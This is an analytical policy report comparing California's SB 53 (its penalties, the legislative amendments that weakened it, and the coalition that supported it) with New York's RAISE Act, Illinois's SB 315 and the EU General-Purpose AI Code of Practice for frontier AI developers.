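The penalty clause covers only large developers. A frontier developer earning $400 million a year would break the law by hiding an incident, but it would face no civil penalty under this clause. Its duty to report therefore fails the last part of the accountability test.

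The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005 per cent for one with $20 billion. The larger company would have to commit 200 violations, each with the maximum penalty, before it owed 1 per cent of its annual revenue. The law does not define a single violation, so a court might have to decide whether a report that arrives ten days late counts as one violation or ten.

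If following its framework would delay a profitable product, a company earning $20 billion would save money by paying the fine. A lawsuit could still hurt the company, because the Attorney General could demand internal documents in court and the company would have to explain itself publicly. Business groups thought a fine of up to $1 million was too high for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The final law does not give companies that time.

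### What legislators changed in September 2025

In July, the bill included independent audits, public reports on internal use and protection for contractors, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Wiener agreed to further additions at that hearing. Legislators then removed or reduced many of these provisions in amendments dated 5 September. In a second analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, the committee explained that the amendments had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, a report for the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

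The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which weakened accountability. However, the July version of the bill applied the $10 million limit only to repeat violations in which a developer knowingly broke the law and created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. A first violation of this kind carried a limit of $1 million. Less serious violations had limits of $100,000 or $10,000, and a company that missed a publication deadline for the first time would have had 30 days to fix it without a penalty. The final law sets a single limit of $1 million for all violations, so it is more lenient on the worst repeat offenders but could be harsher on a company that files late.

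The old maximum would have been 2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million but only 0.05 per cent for one earning $20 billion, so the cut made the most difference to companies near the threshold.

The July version of the bill would have required developers to report any theft of a frontier model's weights. The final law requires a report only if the theft causes death or bodily injury. Legislators also dropped a duty to report when a model first crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. These changes mainly weakened the outcome test. A stolen model can be copied and misused for years, and officials can do most about it in the first days, before anyone is hurt. A report that a model had just become capable of helping to make a weapon would also have given them time to act.

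An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They now send summaries to Cal OES in confidence. This change hurt the bill most on the accountability test, because journalists, researchers and investors cannot question a company about findings they haven't seen. The effect on the outcome test is less clear, because fewer people can spot mistakes but companies may be more candid when their rivals can't read the summaries. Business groups still objected to the confidential version because they feared that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from the state.

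**Contractors.** The July bill protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, as well as employees. The final version protects only certain employees. The committee noted that this leaves out auditors and "red-teamers", outside specialists whom companies hire to find a model's weaknesses by attacking it. The change weakened the outcome test, because these people may be the first to learn of a danger, and the accountability test, because the Attorney General lost protected sources who don't depend on the company for a salary.

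**Audits.** From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their safety plans. The auditor would also have identified any passages too unclear to check, which would have given companies less reason to write vague promises. In July the committee had compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Some people doubted that there were enough qualified auditors, and the 2030 start date was meant to give the profession time to grow. Removing audits made the law weaker on the accountability test, because the Attorney General has to find out about broken promises in some other way. It also made the law weaker on the outcome test, because an auditor might have found a failed safeguard before it caused harm.

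The July text required developers to describe their safety measures "in specific detail", while the final law requires them to describe how they "approach" each subject. The July text would also have made them publish their reasons for releasing a model, the limits of their tests, and any restrictions they had placed on outside evaluators. The final law instead requires summaries of the assessments and of the extent of outside involvement. An expert who reads that a model passed its tests may therefore be unable to judge whether the tests were any good. Without definite statements, it is also harder for a lawyer to show that a company departed from what it said.

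Legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic had used the lower figure in its own proposal. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. As training methods improve, a company may be able to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and the state would have to pass a new law to cover that company. Both changes could deprive the state of early information about dangerous models.

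A less noticed change concerned who receives incident reports. The July version of the bill sent them to the Attorney General, who can sue. The final law sends them to Cal OES, which may pass them on but doesn't have to. An emergency agency may respond faster to a danger, but the accountability test is harder to meet when the office that receives the reports cannot sue.

Some amendments strengthened the bill. At the July hearing, Wiener agreed to lower the casualty threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the final law kept that change. The September amendments also applied basic duties to frontier developers of any size, whereas the July plan would have exempted those with revenue of $100 million or less.

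### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws in force in December 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect the same day, but its requirements on safety frameworks and audits start a year later.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and she signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the amended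 act, which uses California's thresholds, on 27 March 2026. The original combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with California's normal 15 days. The shorter deadline helps most with the outcome test, if the company knows enough after three days to write something useful. New York will also have a dedicated oversight office within its financial regulator, and developers will have to file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026). A specialised office is more likely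 than a general emergency agency to know what to ask, which could help with both tests.

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that California and New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 2028 large developers must pay for an audit every year. That is two years earlier than California's audits would have started. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had passed a similar requirement and then removed it during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

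| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

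Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law. The higher penalty for later violations, $3 million, gives a company that has already been fined a stronger reason to change, but it is only 0.015 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion.

The audits do more for accountability than the higher fines do. An auditor can ask for evidence that a company kept its promises, and the company has to answer. But the auditor measures the company against the company's own framework, so if that framework sets a low standard, the company can pass every year without making its models any safer.

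*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds that the three laws share transparency, safety framework and incident reporting provisions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the states may have coordinated, with California focusing on transparency, New York on incidents and oversight, and Illinois on audits. A large developer operating in all three states would then have to meet the strictest version of each duty, so Illinois's audits could reveal problems in a framework that Californians also rely on.

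The states would get more from this arrangement if they shared what they learned. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposed sending confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. California officials could then learn within days about an incident a developer reported in New York, instead of waiting up to 15 days for a separate report.

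## Why both groups supported SB 53

In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping a legislator draft and promote it. SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode and the Secure AI Project, which work on the risks of advanced AI, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against the concentration of wealth and power in large companies. Economic Security California Action (2025) described the signing as the end of a multi-year campaign the three groups had led with Senator Wiener.

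More than 50 organisations had registered support for SB 53 by 11 September 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They included the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Other supporters were Oakland Privacy, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the trade union SEIU California, and the Signals Network, which helps whistleblowers. The California Legislature's analysis for the final Senate vote also listed the California Democratic Party as a supporter.

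Few of these supporters were legal organisations. One was the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law. No association of trial lawyers registered a position on the bill. Lawyers concerned with accountability contributed mostly as individuals, such as Nathan Calvin at Encode and the law professors who reviewed the California Report.

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener added the requirements for safety documents and incident reports in July. The later votes are therefore better evidence of support for disclosure. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Assembly passed the bill by 59 to 7 on 12 September, with 14 members not voting, and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 to 8.

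### The reasons supporters gave

While the bill awaited Governor Newsom's decision, Senator Scott Wiener's office published *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release with statements from eight supporters. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, said that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future and that AI companies had fewer legal duties than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who directs an AI security programme at the University of California, Berkeley, expected the law to reveal signs of danger in time. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, wanted evidence to improve policy decisions. Their reasons concerned outcomes, and none of the eight supporters mentioned penalties or lawsuits.

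The accountability argument is easier to find in statements from Economic Security California Action and its affiliates. In June 2024, when technology companies were attacking SB 1047, Economic Security Project Action (2024) complained that these companies had operated without real accountability for their effects on people and communities. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Economic Security Project said that the state could now hold AI developers accountable to the public interest. Bovens's definition requires a body that would question the developers, and neither statement names one. But both groups objected to companies having a great deal of power without having to answer to anyone.

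Some supporters had reasons that fit neither group. SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, the public computing service. Economic Security California Action praised this part of the bill for helping researchers and entrepreneurs whom large technology companies would otherwise lock out. The bill also gave labour organisations three of the consortium's 14 seats and required the consortium to place the service within the University of California if possible. These provisions may partly explain why several unions and the university supported the bill.

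Russell, who feared a catastrophe, welcomed the bill, but so did people who thought disclosure would help the industry grow. Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media said that Americans needed to know AI was safe if the country was to win the AI race. Darius Emrani, whose company Scorecard serves people building AI agents, argued that transparency had made self-driving cars safer and could now speed up the safe release of agents.

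### Companies and critics

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the list of supporters, and KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that it was the first large AI company to back the bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed it on 8 September, three days after amendments removed audits and reduced the maximum penalty. The company said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It argued that without a legal duty, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

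Anthropic also asked for later rules to require more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and to give regulators the power to update the requirements. Legislators had just weakened the bill on both points, by letting developers describe their general approach and by removing the Attorney General's power to revise who was covered.

OpenAI had formally opposed the earlier bill in its letter *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), but it registered no position on SB 53. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane argued that national bodies could carry out tests that a state could not, and that inconsistent state rules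 would help Chinese competitors. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and had agreed to work with federal testers, so the proposal would have let it satisfy California by doing what it already planned to do.

Meta's position was less clear. ArcaMax, a news syndicator, reported that a spokesperson did not comment on whether the company opposed any particular bill before the governor, but said that states had proposed many badly written ones. AllMind AI, a news aggregator, described Meta's view of SB 53 as qualified support. Meta also launched a fund to back California candidates who favoured AI and opposed strict regulation, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

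The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague in a letter that the California Legislature's analysis reproduced. It feared that companies would face investigations over what a model might enable rather than what it had done, and that published reports would show criminals where safeguards were weak. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations welcomed the September amendments and said they would drop their opposition if legislators made further changes. They wanted the law to say that a developer was not responsible for a model after an unconnected company had substantially modified it. They also thought existing whistleblower law was good enough.

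A company can let a trade association oppose a bill instead of objecting in its own name, so the silence of most developers is weak evidence that they accepted SB 53.

Other critics thought the bill did too little. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Winshell's headline for the San Francisco Public Press said that the law "trades away safety and liability provisions". Wiener's office said in its press release that SB 53 created no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

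### A shared need for information

Perhaps both groups supported disclosure because neither could do much without facts only the companies had. If so, we would expect supporters to have talked more about missing information than about remedies, and to have objected when legislators reduced the information companies had to provide.

The Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators that the bill would address growing risks and gather more evidence about them. They wrote that companies were then managing these risks with no duty to tell the public how, or to report serious incidents. Lawyers and safety advocates could both make this complaint about missing information, because lawyers need to see a company's promises to enforce them, and safety advocates cannot judge dangers that go unreported.

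The coalition held together after the September amendments cut back the bill's disclosure requirements. The public would no longer see assessments of internal use, and the state would no longer get early reports of stolen models or of models crossing danger thresholds. The sponsors knew they would get much less information than they had asked for, and they still campaigned for the governor's signature.

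### Agreement without a shared purpose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers a different explanation. He noticed that people often agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on fundamental principle, and called this an "incompletely theorized agreement" (Sunstein, 1995, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*). *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) gives the example of protecting endangered species. One person may think that humans have duties to nature, another may want stable ecosystems, and a third may hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine, but all three can support the same law.

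Sunstein's account of the US Sentencing Commission shows how a group can reach such an agreement. The commission's seven members had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people wanted them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed on the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence on how small changes in a sentence affected crime. So the commission put both theories aside and started from the average sentences judges had given.

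California's legislators took a similar approach. Several developers already published safety frameworks, and the legislators made the practice compulsory. They did not decide how safe a model must be, or whether the law's purpose was to compensate victims or to prevent disasters.

Sunstein was writing mainly about judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and have no mandate from voters to impose a philosophy. He accepted that politicians could argue openly about deep principles. But his endangered species example concerns legislation, so his idea also applies to a bill like SB 53.

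Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the concept of an incompletely theorized agreement to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), four years before the bill passed. They were worried about the split between people who studied present harms and people who feared more advanced systems. They thought such an agreement suited this dispute because the problem needed action before anyone could settle the disagreement. They also argued that experts have more influence when they present a common position. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, scientists who opposed missile defences largely agreed on concrete goals, and their work helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence as a result.

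SB 53's supporters gave different reasons for wanting the same text, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Privacy campaigners, unions and researchers worried about human extinction could all support the bill without having to agree on which harm mattered most.

However, nearly every successful coalition would pass this test. Economic Security Project Action and many safety advocates had also backed SB 1047, which would have done far more than require disclosure. Sunstein's idea explains how people with different aims could support the same bill, but the same people could also have supported a stricter one.

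Stix and Maas also warned that a poorly drafted agreement might settle on principles too vague to change anything. Parts of SB 53 avoid this problem, such as the 15-day deadline, which means the same thing to everyone. The duty to describe how a company "approaches" its safeguards is much looser, so a lawyer and a safety advocate can each read it as requiring what they would have written.

### The bill Newsom would sign

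The veto of SB 1047 gave supporters a practical reason to ask for less. If they settled for disclosure because nothing stronger could become law, one would expect them to have backed stronger measures earlier and to have stayed close to what the governor's advisers recommended.

Economic Security Project Action had defended SB 1047, and the Center for AI Safety compared SB 53 unfavourably with it. Wiener added the main disclosure duties to SB 53 only after the California Report came out. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given him the go-ahead. Newsom had accused SB 1047 of threatening innovation. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the new law as a way to build public trust while encouraging innovation.

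Some supporters, however, saw disclosure as the better policy rather than a compromise. Dean Ball had opposed SB 1047 and proposed disclosure on its merits. Anthropic described SB 1047's technical mandates as a fault that SB 53 had corrected.

The legislature had passed SB 1047 in 2024, so the main obstacle to a stronger bill was Newsom's signature. Nobody tested whether he would have signed SB 53 with its audits or its $10 million maximum penalty still in place. Illinois adopted annual audits less than a year later, though under a different governor. A disclosure bill was probably the safest one to send to Newsom, but he might have signed a stronger one.

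### What disclosure cost the companies

The bill may have passed because companies found disclosure easy and hoped it would prevent stricter rules. If so, we would expect developers that already published safety documents to have been the most willing to support it. We would also expect companies to have tried to limit later rules, and opposition to have faded as legislators reduced the bill's requirements.

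Anthropic fits the first prediction. It already published a safety policy and long reports on its models, so the bill required little more of it, and it would gain if rivals had to do the same. The Secure AI Project's coalition promoted the bill to legislators by saying that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. OpenAI's proposal fits the prediction about limiting further rules, since it would have let companies substitute other commitments for California's requirements. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* found that most technology companies accepted the result, especially if it helped bring about a federal law.

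But the trade associations kept objecting after the amendments of 5 September, when the bill's requirements were lightest. Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure and more adaptable rules, which a company trying to prevent stricter regulation would be unlikely to do. By August 2026, OpenAI was also asking California for more regulation, after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company's motives are still hard to establish either way, because one that hoped to forestall stricter laws would have had little reason to say so in a public letter.

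SB 53's low cost helps explain why it met less resistance than SB 1047, but not why advocates wanted it, since they had been willing to impose much higher costs a year earlier. The veto of SB 1047 best explains why they settled for disclosure, and their need for information explains why they still thought a disclosure law was worth a year's work.

### What each group can do with the ban on false statements

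The ban on false statements shows how one clause can serve both groups. Suppose a large developer announces that it tested a new model and found it could not give expert help with biological weapons, when two of its internal tests had shown that it could.

For a lawyer, the announcement gives the Attorney General grounds to sue if the state can show that it was materially false or misleading. If the company claimed good faith, its own test results would be the obvious evidence against it. The state would not need to show that the model had injured anyone, although most legal claims about dangerous products begin with an injury.

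The clause is more useful to safety advocates before anyone sues, because outsiders can trust a company's reassurances more when lying is risky. For example, suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability that their developers know about, and that the other 80 are truthfully described as safe. If developers also describe 10 of the 20 dangerous models as safe, the public hears 90 reassurances, of which about 11 per cent are false. If fear of a lawsuit reduces those 10 false reassurances to 2, the total falls to 82, of which about 2 per cent are false. The developers of the other 18 dangerous models have to admit the danger or say nothing about it, and outsiders can learn something from either response.

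The numbers are invented, and the benefit depends on developers knowing the truth. If a company's tests miss a danger, its reassurance will be wrong but still honest and reasonable. The law exempts such statements, so the clause does nothing to improve poor tests. The clause may also lead in-house lawyers to advise the company to say as little as the law allows.

The two groups might disagree about how to enforce the clause. Suppose the developer corrects its announcement after a week, before anyone has misused the model. A lawyer concerned with accountability may still want a penalty, because the company misled the public and a penalty would deter others. A safety advocate may prefer leniency if it encourages companies to correct their mistakes quickly. SB 53 leaves the choice to the Attorney General, who may sue under the clause but does not have to.

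### What the agreement left undecided

Stix and Maas called this kind of agreement a "stopgap". It can break down unexpectedly because the parties have not worked out where their agreement ends. It can also cut short a debate that might have led both sides to a better policy. SB 53 is open to this objection because it does not say what should happen when a company truthfully reports that its model is dangerous. The company may still release the model if its own framework allows it. A lawyer concerned with accountability might want people the model hurts to be able to claim compensation, while a safety advocate might want an official to be able to stop the release.

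California has time to spend three years learning from reports if catastrophic systems are 20 years away, but not if they are two years away. Agreeing to wait is therefore much riskier on the timeline in *AI 2027* than it is if change is gradual.

Sunstein saw advantages in leaving large questions open. People who lose a particular dispute "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has rejected their whole theory. They can try again, and the law can change as people learn more. Supporters of SB 1047 could support SB 53 without conceding that liability was a bad idea.

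The agreement can also help the state regulate further later. To judge companies' safety claims, a government needs those claims in writing and staff who can understand them. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight new staff and about $2 million a year under an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish annual anonymized summaries of whistleblowers' reports. Legislators could draw on both such staff and the summaries to write stricter rules.

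Illinois provides some support for this argument. Its audit requirement depends on developers having a written framework for auditors to check, and the largest companies were already publishing one for California when Illinois passed its law. California has not committed to adding to SB 53. The Department of Technology's required yearly review covers only which models and companies the law should apply to, so supporters of audits, liability or a power to stop releases would have to persuade the legislature separately.

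## The European code of practice, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which covers products ranging from chatbots to medical device software, takes effect in stages. Its duties for companies that make general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, five months before SB 53 took effect. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. SB 53 relies mainly on public documents, whereas under the European rules companies send most of the detail to the AI Office and publish summaries at most.

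### What the act requires and what the code adds

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Article 55 of the AI Act also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against attack, and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

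Systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's narrower definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants could pose a systemic risk in Europe without injuring anyone.

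The act leaves many details open. For example, it requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies such details in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, set out in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

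Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories greater trust because they are open about how they comply. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But signing gives no immunity, because following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the act.

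A company that refuses to sign the code still has all the duties in the act, and it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough to meet them. Companies that released models before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### How experts drafted the code

In autumn 2024 the Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups took part in consultations. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the four working groups, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of another. Both also reviewed the draft of the California Report, which may help explain why the two systems rely on similar documents.

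The experts presented a third draft in March 2025 and gave participants until 30 March to comment. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for those whose models carried systemic risk. It had no key performance indicators (measurable targets for each commitment), and the experts warned that the final version would have none either. They strengthened the reporting commitments instead. This change would make it harder for lawyers to hold providers accountable, because missing a numerical target is easier to prove than failing to take "appropriate" measures.

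The final code was due on 2 May but came out on 10 July (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's New AI Rulebook*). Its safety chapter has ten commitments. The experts could have merged several commitments into one, so the smaller number does not by itself show that they weakened the code.

### Must companies assess risks to fundamental rights?

Rights organisations objected to how the drafts treated non-discrimination, privacy and other fundamental rights. In November 2024 the first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. That left four risks that every company had to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

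The Center for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, complained that the change made it optional to assess threats to people's rights. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the act through the European Parliament, and other legislators argued in a letter to the Commission that a voluntary code should not narrow a text that elected legislators had agreed on. Their legal argument was good because the act's definition of systemic risk covers threats to fundamental rights.

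The shorter list suited developers, who would have less to assess, and safety advocates who wanted companies to concentrate on the deadliest risks. It also had a practical justification, because researchers can test whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon more easily than they can test a general-purpose model for all the discrimination it might cause. Much of that discrimination depends on how an employer or a bank uses the model. The act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring, but the EU later postponed many of them until December 2027, so they do not yet make up for the omission of discrimination from the list.

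The final code is a compromise. A signatory must list the risks its model might pose, including risks to fundamental rights as well as to health, safety, security and society, and decide whether each one is systemic. It must treat the four risks the code names as systemic, regardless of its own assessment.

Suppose a company finds that its model ranks women's job applications below men's. The company has to consider the problem, but it might conclude that the harm comes from how employers use the model and is not systemic. The code would then not require it to analyse the risk further or hold back the model because of it. A company could not dismiss the risk of biological weapons this way. It would have to define measurable levels of danger for that risk and explain the safeguards each level required.

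The code therefore protects more strongly against the harms that worried signatories of the 2023 extinction statement than against those that worried Bender and Gebru. Its incident reporting rules cover the two kinds of harm more equally, because a signatory of the code must report a serious breach of rights even if it had decided beforehand that the risk was not systemic.

### What a developer tells the AI Office

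The main document is the safety and security framework, in which a company describes how it assesses risks and decides which ones are acceptable. The company sets its own danger levels, as in California. Unlike SB 53, the code requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art", so a company cannot comply by honestly describing poor methods. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the next level. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of giving it final approval.

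The code also allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if the signatory judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for mistakes. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold, restrict or recall it. SB 53 has no such rule. The signatory still makes the judgement, but the AI Office can question it. This gives safety advocates a commitment about how companies act as well as what they document.

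When a company brings a model to market, it must also give the AI Office a model report. Samwald and colleagues ask for much more than California's transparency report:

- The company must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would stop being true.
- It must provide all the test results that bear on the risks, and describe how it ran and scored the tests.
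- It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.
- It must describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The random samples are useful because a test score can mislead. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 95 per cent of questions about dangerous viruses. An expert who reads the answers may notice that the model refused most of the questions and answered the rest correctly. The low score would then show that the refusals worked, but little about what the model knows. The summary of results that California requires might not mention the refusals.

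A company must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or the company is about to release a better one. It must also update the report if an incident or a near miss undermines its reasons for thinking the risks are acceptable.

The report may come too late to prevent a bad release. The company has to provide it "by the time" the model reaches the market, and the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company sends a shorter version first. The code doesn't make the company wait for the office to read or approve the report. The code covers models that a company uses internally, but a model that never reaches the market needs no model report. California's confidential summaries of internal risks could reveal a danger not covered in the European report.

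### What the public and outside researchers get

A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It does not have to publish a summary of a model's report if the model is as safe as one it has already assessed under the code. Large developers in California must publish their frameworks and a report on each new model whether or not this is necessary to assess or reduce risks, though they may redact them.

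Independent researchers can learn more because a signatory normally has to let qualified outside evaluators test a model before releasing it. The signatory can skip this testing if the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified, but it must justify the omission in its model report.

After release, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model. They must also have access to a version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can hide a dangerous ability, and to any written reasoning the model produces. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on disclosing flaws, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The California Report had called for this kind of protection, but SB 53 does not provide it.

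The company chooses the evaluators, although it must publish its criteria for choosing them. It could admit only a few and argue that the number was adequate. Evaluators also examine what a model can do, not whether the company kept its promises, so they do not replace the auditors whom legislators removed from SB 53.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

According to a summary by the compliance firm Standard Intelligence, Article 3(49) of the act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

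| What the model led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, so the table does not rank harms by severity. Speed probably matters more for attacks and power cuts because they may still be spreading when the company reports them. The deadline runs from when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

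Suppose a company discovers on 1 March that someone has stolen the weights of its best model, but nobody has been hurt. If it has signed the code, it must send the AI Office an initial report by 6 March describing the harm, the chain of events and its response. If it reports on that last permitted day, its next update is due four weeks later, by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, it has until 19 June to send a final report explaining the root cause. Under SB 53, the company would have to report the theft only if it caused death or bodily injury.

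The duties of companies that have not signed the code are less clear. The act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a break-in that causes no other serious harm may not count as one. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argued that the act covered the best-known AI break-in of summer 2026 but might not cover future ones.

The code does less for employees who want to report a problem themselves. It lists protection from retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture and leaves the binding rules to the EU's whistleblower directive.

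### Who signed

About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

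Meta refused to sign any of it. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi reported that the US government also criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

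The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had invited every provider to sign. In a press release quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she said that the code suited the needs of AI stakeholders because they had helped to design it. A rights advocate might distrust the code because industry helped to design it. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code does place demands on companies, although Meta may have objected mainly to the copyright chapter or to the precedent. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter was the clearest account yet of how the EU expected developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might influence practice elsewhere.

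### What happened after August 2026

The Commission got its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The EU had amended the AI Act that year to delay the rules for high-risk uses, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that the delay did not directly affect general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the new powers let the AI Office demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines.

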